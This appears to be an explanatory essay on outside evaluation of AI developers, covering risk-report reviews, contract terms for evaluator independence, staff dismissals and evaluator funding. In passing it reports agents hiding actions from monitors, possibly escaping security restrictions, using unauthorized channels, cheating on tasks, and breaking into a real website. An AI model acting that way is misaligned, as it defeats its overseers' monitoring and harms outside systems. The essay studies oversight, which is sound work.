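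Finally, METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic had removed short passages about its training methods, data and internal research, and marked each gap. METR considered whether the stated reasons were good, whether they outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether any of the missing information affected METR's disagreements. It accepted all the redactions but identified two that mattered to its assessment. One removed an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as computing power. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

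The estimate mattered because a large jump in computing power would have made a large jump in ability more likely. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said in the final report that it had shared the estimate. But METR couldn't check the number directly, so it had to trust Anthropic, and readers had to trust METR.

### Later reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR finished its review of the pilot report before publication, but its 2026 reviews came out weeks or months after the reports they covered. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February 11 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with a review of a revised version. In May, it did the same for the automated research section of Anthropic's broader February risk report, and recommended that readers use the review of the original version.

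When a review comes after publication, the public has only an unchecked report until then, but readers can see what the company wrote before anyone corrected it. Readers of the pilot report know that METR raised 23 issues with an earlier draft, but they can't see most of the ones Anthropic resolved.

Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, 2026, covered the period up to July 15. Its 186 pages addressed the dangers of misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. An outsider testing Claude as a customer could not have discovered this, because it concerned how the company had set up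 the model for its contractors.

This time METR reviewed two sections separately. In METR's *Updates*, the misalignment review is dated October 20 and the automated research review November 5, 67 and 83 days after the report came out. If Anthropic publishes every three months, it could have its next report nearly ready before reviewers finish reviewing the last one.

SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's case on biological risk, which METR lacks the expertise to judge. It could see the non-public data Anthropic used and ask follow-up questions. Dividing the work by subject should produce better criticism than asking one group to review everything. But because SecureBio licenses tests to developers, it may have to judge results from tests it wrote. It would know the weaknesses of those tests better than anyone, but might also be inclined to defend the tests.

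Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, can request an external review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, but would have liked it to do so at least for the next one. The reviews therefore still depended on the company's willingness to cooperate.

METR published a second document on November 5, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives METR's uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times and quotes METR's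 Ajeya Cotra, who read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

This time Anthropic's redactions were extensive. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. In its summary, available in German translation as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. METR also provided a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

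McCandlish has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing ways to speed up progress would add to the danger METR was studying. But the remaining text is still hard to check after the redactions. METR's table at least shows readers which parts of the argument they are taking on trust.

### The Frontier Risk Report

Reviewers who wait for developers' risk reports can assess only the companies that write them, and only on the subjects those companies choose. METR took another approach in early 2026, examining whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin operating without human knowledge or permission. It published its findings in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

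Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told it what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly it was making progress. METR ran its own tests on the models and combined the results with this information. It assessed the companies as they were between February 16 and March 16, whether or not they were about to release anything, so it could include models the public had never seen. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

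METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could use, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy one week before the planned publication date, then corrected small errors and added some information in response to their comments.

Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but a company with embarrassing results would have had the most reason to leave. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the exercise and dropped out.

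The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR told readers that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR itself decided what was important, and it didn't individually mention some interesting supporting details that the companies removed. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because it needs good relationships with the companies. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability" and that future assessments need clearer rules on disclosure.

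### Producing evidence and reviewing it

The Frontier Risk Report combined both kinds of work, and most organizations have to decide how much of each to do. Reviewing needs less computing power than testing but can take a lot of staff time. *Lessons from External Review* describes how six people examined a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Each worked about one day a week for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of work for one person. That is more than the three embedded pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI took together. The reviewers had little contact with the company, which clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end.

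Evaluators who get more access also have more to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that METR's six embedded staff would spend most of their capacity just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. This is a guess from someone who sells security services, but it fits the Hugging Face investigation, where three people needed AI agents to read the records.

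Both reviews and tests can make companies easier to compare. Buck expects reviews to do this better, but rates tests of dangerous abilities as easy to compare between companies and METR's review of the pilot report as hard. Public safety scorecards, which only analyze existing evidence, are also easy to compare. How easily companies can be compared probably depends on whether the outsider asks every company the same questions and publishes the answers in the same form, but a reviewer of a risk report usually has to follow the structure the company chose.

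For the Frontier Risk Report, METR collected similar information from four companies over the same month. This could have allowed a good comparison between them, but METR deliberately avoided inviting one. Buck explains that comparisons pressure companies to improve but also make it more damaging for a company to share unflattering information. METR's choice was reasonable for a first attempt. If it does the same every time, though, the public will learn about the average danger but very little about which company is creating most of it.

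Reviewers also depend more on what the developer shows them. A tester with good access can discover something the company doesn't know, but a reviewer relies on the company's records and has to decide what to assume if the company withholds one. Making a best guess lets a company benefit from withholding bad news, while assuming the worst may lead employees who know more to dismiss the result. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard that rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little. Some Google DeepMind staff found the scorecard less credible as a result. A reviewer can avoid some of this problem by giving a best estimate of the risk and grading the company's evidence separately.

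### Whether a review lends credibility to a weak case

A developer that writes a risk report decides which dangers to discuss and which evidence to present. If a respected reviewer then agrees with the conclusion, the company can advertise the agreement, and few people will read far enough to learn how narrow the question was. METR's agreement on the pilot report, for example, covered sabotage by a model acting on its own and did not address whether Opus 4 could help a person make a biological weapon.

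METR's May 2026 review of the section on automated research provides the best answer to this objection. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included the survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) criticized the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research showing that such surveys tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and with 16 people a single answer is more than 6% of the total. METR added that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely, which Anthropic had not considered in its argument.

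METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. By May it had other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR therefore agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic had not shown it to be true. A reviewer who can publish both judgments can accept a conclusion without endorsing the argument for it.

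Some of that other evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model. The company was right about the risk, but its report did not adequately support that conclusion at the time. This will matter more with a more dangerous model, because waiting a few months to see whether anything goes wrong would be a poor way to check the risk.

The case is also evidence against strictly separating the two jobs. METR could correct Anthropic's argument without rejecting its conclusion partly because it had tested the model itself. Another organization's tests might have worked equally well, as Buck's division of labor would require, but someone outside the company had to run them.

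Even a careful review that questions a developer's methods but accepts its conclusion can be taken as an endorsement as it spreads. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting but affirmed that the risk was low. A company's publicity could easily mention only the second judgment. Reviewers can make this harder by stating both judgments in their first sentence and listing the serious dangers the developer left out. For the August report, that list could have started with hacking, which Anthropic did not include among its three main threats.

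## Agreeing who controls publication

METR said publicly that it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but that Anthropic had not shown the conclusion to be true. If Anthropic had had the right to approve the review, it could have kept the first judgment and removed the second. The developer and the evaluator should agree in their contract, before the work begins, on who has the final say over publication. Once the developer knows the findings, it will judge every clause by its effect on them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that cybersecurity testers already agree on written rules of engagement before they attack a client's systems.

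These invented wordings show how each clause can protect an evaluator's independence or defeat it:

| Clause | Wording that protects independence | Wording that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The evaluator will answer the agreed questions and may report other serious problems it finds. | The evaluator will comment only on the listed questions. |
| Access | The developer will grant further requests unless it gives a specific written reason. | The developer will provide further information as it sees fit. |
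| Confidentiality | Confidential information means the kinds of material listed here. | Confidential information means anything the evaluator learns or produces. |
| Advance sight | The developer may point out errors in the draft. The evaluator decides what to change. | The evaluator will revise the draft until the developer accepts it. |
| Redaction | The developer may remove only the listed kinds of information. The evaluator may say that it did, and whether this matters. | The evaluator will publish nothing without the developer's written approval. |
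| Time limits | The evaluator may publish if the developer has not replied within ten working days. | The evaluator may publish once the developer has finished its review. |
| Escalation | The evaluator may take serious unresolved concerns to the board. | The evaluator will raise concerns only with its contact at the company. |
| Legal protection | The developer will not sue the evaluator, or cut off its access, over good-faith work within the scope. | The evaluator accepts all liability arising from its tests. |
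| Termination | If the work ends early, the evaluator may say so and publish what it has found. | If the work ends early, the evaluator will return all material and make no statement. |

### Scope and access

A narrow scope is often sensible, and three people with six days at OpenAI could not have investigated everything about the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI had defined the incident as the period they studied, July 7 to 13. OpenAI later said at the Black Hat security conference that agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13. Both matters were outside the agreed scope, so METR and Redwood did not cover them. METR and Redwood also had no mandate to confirm anything in OpenAI's report on the attack and did not see it before it came out, so readers should not take the independent report as support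 for OpenAI's.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report except an agreed description of the scope and terms. That exception let readers see how much the investigation had left out. An evaluator who has to accept a narrow scope should at least insist on the right to publish a description of that scope.

Anthropic's October agreement with METR puts customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of its models) off limits. Anthropic considers architecture especially likely to leak. But a model's architecture can affect how much of its reasoning it writes in readable form. METR can test how informative the visible reasoning is, but without architecture details it may not be able to find out why a new model writes less of it.

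Nobody can list in advance everything an evaluator will need, so the contract also has to let evaluators ask for more. METR and Redwood got four extra days at OpenAI because the company agreed to the extension. Evaluators depend less on such goodwill if they have a right to make further requests and to publish any refusals. The company can still refuse, but it has to consider how the refusal will look.

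### Confidentiality

Developers worry that evaluators embedded in their offices will take secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees observe embedded evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The bar on working at two companies is reasonable, though it would strain a field with few qualified people. Constant observation would do more harm, because employees would be reluctant to criticize their company to an evaluator while a colleague listened.

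Evaluators can reduce the need for such measures by protecting information well. METR (2026) gets regular advice from outside security experts, has security tests and audits at least once a year, and automatically escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. Even so, in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case, but developers can reasonably ask about an evaluator's security before sharing secrets.

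Strict confidentiality can weaken an evaluation organization's internal checks. After the March pilot at Anthropic, METR (2026) gave the company a 26-page report, but only some METR staff received even a redacted version. The evaluators' colleagues outside the developer's offices can't properly review findings if they see only part of the evidence, so the contract should let at least one of them read everything.

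The contract should also settle who keeps the evaluators' notes. If evaluators have to destroy their notes as soon as they leave, they will struggle to defend a finding that the developer later disputes. A neutral third party could hold the notes instead.

Publication depends most on how the contract defines confidential information. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies often impose such terms on the firms they work with, and the clause does little harm if the definition is narrow. But under the terms OpenAI published in November 2025, an evaluator's own work product counts as confidential information. A contract that combined that definition with the clause Reuters saw would let the developer veto the entire report.

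Courts can also order evaluators to hand over documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that the evaluator tell the developer about such an order, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. The contract should state that its confidentiality terms do not limit anyone's legal right to report wrongdoing.

### Redaction and approval

A developer with a right of approval can refuse publication for any reason or bargain over every sentence. If it can only redact listed kinds of information, it has to identify each passage it wants removed and explain which category the passage falls into, and the evaluator can publish the rest.

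Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitoring system misses 30% of harmful actions because of a particular setting. With a redaction right, the company could remove the name of the setting, which an attacker might exploit, but the 30% figure would stay in the report. With a right of approval, the company could block the report until the evaluator changed "30%" to "some".

This works only if the list of permitted redactions is narrow. Amodei's proposal would let a developer redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. "Commercially sensitive" is the weakest part of the list, because almost any bad news about safety could hurt a company that hopes to sell shares to the public. It would be better to limit it to technical or business details that a competitor could use,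 which would usually include training methods but not poor safety results.

The evaluator also has to be free to say that something is missing. Otherwise readers will assume they have seen all the important evidence, and may blame the evaluator for an argument that is weak only because the company removed the support for it. If readers know about a gap but not its importance, they can only guess whether the missing text would change the conclusion. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR briefly stated that, apart from the cases it noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A statement like this reveals no secrets. Readers have to trust the evaluator's judgment about what is important, but the evaluator has read the missing text and has less reason than the company to play it down.

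Developers can also leave information out of their own reports without redacting anything. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it received the unredacted text and could judge the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. That section of Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, but METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out. A contract for such a review should let the reviewer comment on any important missing evidence, whether or not the company marked the omission.

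A good redaction clause can't prevent developers from influencing a report in gentler ways. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Some of these changes probably improved the reports, since developers can spot real errors and evaluators shouldn't publish weak accusations. But readers can't tell helpful comments from pressure unless they see the comments. Evaluators could publish the developer's comments on the draft, or at least any remaining disagreements.

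### Deadlines and early endings

A company that can't refuse publication may still be able to delay it until few people care. The public summary of the monitoring pilot at OpenAI appeared 72 days after the work ended. Whatever caused that gap, a similar delay would take up most of the time between the quarterly reports that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends.

The contract should therefore set a deadline for the developer's comments and let the evaluator publish once it passes. A week was enough for four companies to suggest small corrections to the *Frontier Risk Report*. Evaluators may need to withhold the details of an unrepaired security flaw for longer, but they can publish their other findings on time and add those details after the repair. The contract should also set a final date for publishing the details, or a developer could suppress them by never fixing the flaw.

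Developers may also want the right to withdraw. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could leave without public notice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a less secretive exit clause, under which a developer could block the findings but the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates. The developer would still have a veto, but using it would attract attention. This may be a reasonable concession to persuade a nervous company to try its first assessment, but it would be a poor term for a permanent team, whose reports matter most when the company dislikes them.

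A developer also needs to be able to remove an evaluator who misuses access. The contract should list the grounds for removal, require written reasons and let the evaluator's organization send a replacement. If the developer can end the arrangement at will, evaluators will have that in mind whenever they write something critical.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei promised that outside evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. In a public letter that eventually had more than 200 signatures, evaluators asked for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

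The private negotiations did not match these promises. In the week of October 12, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over embedded evaluators' reports as late as October 5, citing two people familiar with the talks. One source said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by October 8.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and decisions about what to publish. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

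On October 14, METR proposed conditions for embedded evaluation. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators to be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has a narrow right to redact but no veto, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

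The agreement with METR belongs to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact the report, but they can publicly challenge the redactions.
- In the third, they have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

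METR's terms meet most of evaluators' requests on publication. The first tier is more worrying. SecureBio is in that tier for its review of Anthropic's August risk report, and Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving it more access and freedom afterward, which gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic in this review. There is no sign that it has done so, but the pressure is unnecessary. Anthropic could protect itself from an unfamiliar evaluator by limiting the sensitive information it shares at first, while still letting the evaluator publish its conclusions.

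OpenAI's terms came under scrutiny a week later, when METR and Redwood published their summary of the monitoring pilot. OpenAI had received a 61-page report, while the public summary was broad, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. The summary revealed that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and that OpenAI's Codex agents might have been able to escape security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

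The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. This doesn't match what OpenAI had told Reuters about its standard practice, and it differs from the Hugging Face investigation the same summer, in which METR could say whether the redactions mattered. Readers of the pilot's summary can't tell what kind of information OpenAI removed or whether it would change the overall picture.

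Two points favor OpenAI. The exercise was a pilot, and UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the evaluators said they had not intended it to provide full public transparency. Details of a monitoring system could also help a misbehaving agent or an outside attacker. But neither point explains why evaluators could not reveal that a redaction existed. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

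### OpenAI's dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on it.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On September 1, The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood scientist who worked on the investigation, and wanted to see the researchers' messages to him on the app Signal. Some of the three had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI fired them a week later. Greenblatt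 denies being the source, and all three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

The researchers link their dismissals to their work on safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He told the Journal that he had permission to discuss a proposal on model design with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it.

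Wang said that OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to her, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company said they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI told the Journal that using Signal was against its rules but was not the only reason for the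 dismissals.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in how people see their conduct. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a messaging rule and also be unpopular for arguing, as Korbak said he did, that METR needed more access.

The dismissals could damage outside evaluation even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak said he was hearing that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. This is secondhand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company, but it is plausible. If employees see the main contact for an outside investigation lose his job and don't know exactly what he did wrong, they can't be sure what is safe to say to the next investigator.

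### Rules for staff who talk to evaluators

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for employees who deal with auditors. A contract between a developer and an evaluator could include the following:

- Employees may discuss anything relevant to the assessment unless it is on a short written list of excluded subjects.
- The company provides an approved channel for messages, and says whether staff may use disappearing messages or personal phones.
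- Evaluators may interview employees without a manager or lawyer in the room, and need not reveal who told them what.
- An employee who reveals something by accident can report it to a named person, who tells the evaluator to delete it.
- The company will not punish good-faith conversations with evaluators. If it disciplines someone over such a conversation, it gives written reasons to the employee and to an independent board member.

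These rules would also protect the developer. A company with a written list of subjects and channels can show that an employee ignored it, instead of asking the public to take its word that a breach occurred. The rules would not protect someone who gives secrets to a journalist or a competitor.

The developer should repeat the rules in its staff policies, because its employees are not parties to the contract with the evaluator and may be unable to enforce it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also proposes protecting whistleblowers among the evaluators from retaliation by their own organization. This is sensible, because an evaluation group that wants to be invited back might try to silence a difficult employee.

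### Escalation

Publishing a finding does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and some findings are too dangerous to publish. The contract should therefore name the people inside the company whom evaluators can contact if the staff they work with do too little about a finding.

METR's report on its March pilot describes no such procedure, but Anthropic still acted quickly on some findings. In less than 24 hours, it fixed a bug that had left the work of subagents (agents that other agents start to do part of a task) unmonitored. Informal reporting works well when the company agrees that a problem is urgent and the fix is easy, but it would work less well if the fix meant delaying a profitable model.

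The simplest formal option is to name a senior executive, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must read the findings and oversee the company's response. This keeps a serious problem from staying within the team that caused it. But the executive works for the company and may lack the power to order an expensive fix.

A board or another oversight body can overrule management. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. For this to work, the contract must define which concerns qualify, and the body must be independent enough to act on them. The three former OpenAI researchers wrote to the Safety and Security Committee on October 8, and the company replied publicly in a note from its research leaders. The committee may have looked into the matter privately, but the public heard only from the management whose decision the researchers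 disputed.

In exceptional cases, evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body with the power to investigate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives possible legal violations and imminent threats to safety as examples. The contract would name the body and list what the evaluator must still leave out. Developers may resist such reporting because it exposes them to legal action, and a voluntary arrangement can't force them to accept it.

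The paper recommends that developers adopt the first two routes now and add government escalation as embedded assessments develop. That order is realistic, but government escalation would matter most if a company's leaders were themselves the problem. Escalation also makes redaction less harmful, since a board or regulator could still read the redacted material. A developer that wants broad redaction rights should therefore accept stronger escalation rights in return.

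Evaluators also need to know whether the company acted on their recommendations, but those who are not there continuously may not find out until their next visit. The paper proposes that developers publish which recommendations they accept, when they will carry them out and why they reject the others.

### Evaluators without a contract

Many people test AI systems under only the terms that every customer accepts. They don't need a developer's approval to publish, but they have little protection. A researcher who tries to make a model produce dangerous instructions can look just like a criminal doing the same thing, and the company may close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

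In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer good-faith evaluators a legal safe harbor, which protects them from legal reprisals, and a technical one, which protects them from losing their accounts. Both are necessary, because a promise not to sue is little help to researchers who can no longer use the model. There is a precedent in the software industry, where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends that organizations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorized and promise not to take legal action over it.

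Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop that October where many speakers supported such protections. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on the law of security research, explained that existing protections for security testing may not cover research on discrimination, toxic language or other harmful outputs. Geiger added that real examples of research deterred by legal fears would help persuade lawmakers. This suggests that few cases had been documented by then, though researchers who abandon a project for legal reasons rarely announce it.

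Evaluators also need to know where to report what they find. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that professional security testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but that nothing similar existed for AI. A flaw in a model's programming interface can affect every company that has built a product on it, so telling only the model's developer may leave others exposed.

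It is unclear which leading developers have adopted both parts of the safe harbor since 2024. Anthropic's three tiers don't replace the safe harbor, because they cover only evaluators the company has chosen to work with. Before relying on a developer's policy, a researcher should check whether it covers safety research as well as security flaws, protects accounts, and allows appeals. Appeals matter because the company will usually decide whether the research was in good faith.

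A safe harbor binds only the developer that offers it. When a model in one of Irregular's tests broke into a real website, the website's owner had made no promise to Irregular or to OpenAI. Evaluators who test what agents can do on the open internet could face legal claims from people whose systems the agents damage. Only a change in the law could protect them, and lawmakers would have good reason to require careful containment in return.

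## Paying evaluators and managing conflicts of interest

An evaluator may soften a report if the company it criticizes pays the evaluator's staff, even when a contract protects its right to publish. When Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026, it acknowledged that the field had no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The money can come from the assessed developer, the evaluator's donors, a fund shared by developers, a compulsory levy or a government. The source affects who chooses the evaluator and who can end its work, and those powers probably influence findings more than the payment itself does.

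### What a critical finding can cost the evaluator

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that the quality of an audit depends on how likely the auditor is to discover a problem and then report it. Better access and more time help auditors discover problems, while payment mostly affects whether they report them.

Auditors spend a lot of effort learning how a new client works. Changing auditors means repeating that effort, so a client will usually pay its existing auditor somewhat more than the audit costs. In DeAngelo's account, the auditor loses that extra income if the client leaves, which gives it a reason to keep quiet about a problem. But an auditor with many clients could lose the others too if people found out it had kept quiet. DeAngelo therefore expected large auditing firms to be more honest than small ones that depend on a single client.

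Some invented numbers show how these pressures compare. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator work worth $2 million a year after costs, and would normally continue for five years. Money that arrives later is worth less today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the client is worth

2/1.1 + 2/1.1² + 2/1.1³ + 2/1.1⁴ + 2/1.1⁵ = $7.6 million.

If reporting a critical finding raises the chance of losing this client by 30 percentage points, reporting it has an expected cost of 0.3 × $7.6 million, or about $2.3 million. If the evaluator hides the finding, there is a 10% chance that someone exposes it and the evaluator loses $15 million through damage to its reputation, so hiding it has an expected cost of $1.5 million. An evaluator that cared only about money would hide the finding, because the expected cost is about $0.8 million lower.

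Several changes would reverse that result:

| Arrangement | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays the evaluator | $2.3 million | $1.5 million |
| A fund assigns the evaluator, and the developer can't drop it | None | $1.5 million |
| The evaluator has to hand over to another group after two years | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Others repeat some of the tests, which doubles the chance of exposure | $2.3 million | $3.0 million |

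The fund can work without fully protecting evaluators from losing work over critical findings. With these numbers, an evaluator does better by reporting honestly as long as a critical finding raises the chance of losing the work by less than about 20 percentage points. The change in the last row also improves the evaluator's incentives, without changing who pays.

The example understates the evaluator's risk because it assumes that only the criticized developer might leave. Only a handful of companies make the most capable models, and they may all prefer a lenient evaluator. If a second client of the same value becomes 15 percentage points more likely to leave, the cost of reporting rises to about $3.4 million. DeAngelo's argument for large firms is weaker in a market like this. It also failed to hold for Arthur Andersen, which was one of the world's largest accounting firms and had thousands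 of clients besides the energy company Enron. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

Most evaluators probably never do this calculation. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued in 2006 that conflicts of interest mainly affect auditors unconsciously, a process they called "moral seduction". People who want a particular answer examine the evidence against it more critically than the evidence for it. Each small concession then makes the next one seem normal. If this is right, removing the conflict of interest should work better than threatening to punish dishonest evaluators, which will do little because the biased ones believe they are being honest.

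AI evaluation involves many judgment calls that this kind of bias can influence. METR had good reasons not to count successes GPT-5.4 achieved by cheating, but an evaluator who hoped for a higher estimate could have found respectable reasons for a different rule.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold packages of mortgages to investors paid credit rating agencies to grade how safe the packages were. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) use this as a warning for AI in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A bank that did not get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could try another. Investors relied on the grades and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it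 had rated AAA in 2006.

The agencies' concern for their reputations failed to prevent this, partly because a few large banks brought them much of their business. Regulations also required many investors to hold highly rated securities, so the agencies could keep selling ratings even if people trusted them less. AI evaluators already depend on a few large customers. They could also gain guaranteed demand if laws required developers to buy an evaluation but let them choose among licensed evaluators.

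Besides payment, the failure had two causes that an independent payer would not have fixed. The agencies underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide at once, a mistake that an agency with no conflict of interest could also have made. Banks also had access to the agencies' rating software, so they could adjust a package until it just reached the grade they wanted, much as a developer with a copy of a test can choose the version of a model that scores best on it.

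The attempt to reform how credit rating agencies are paid suggests that changing how AI evaluators are paid could also be difficult. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never created the board. Issuers still usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

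### A randomized trial in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing who pays evaluators can help comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to submit yearly audits of their emissions, and the factories normally choose and pay the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state's regulator to test a different system for two years, randomly assigning 233 of 473 factories to it and leaving the rest under the existing rules.

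Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians revisited some of the factories to remeasure the same pollutants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The researchers took their own measurements at factories under both systems so they could compare the audits with more accurate measurements.

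Auditors under the old system often reported falsely that factories complied with the law. They put only 7% of readings for particles in factory smoke above the legal limit, while the researchers' measurements put 59% above it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the people. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

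The Gujarat trial changed several things together, so it can't show the effect of changing only the payer. Repeated measurements and rewards for accuracy may have produced much of the effect. Someone who cites the trial in favor of a pooled fund for AI should therefore want those measures too.

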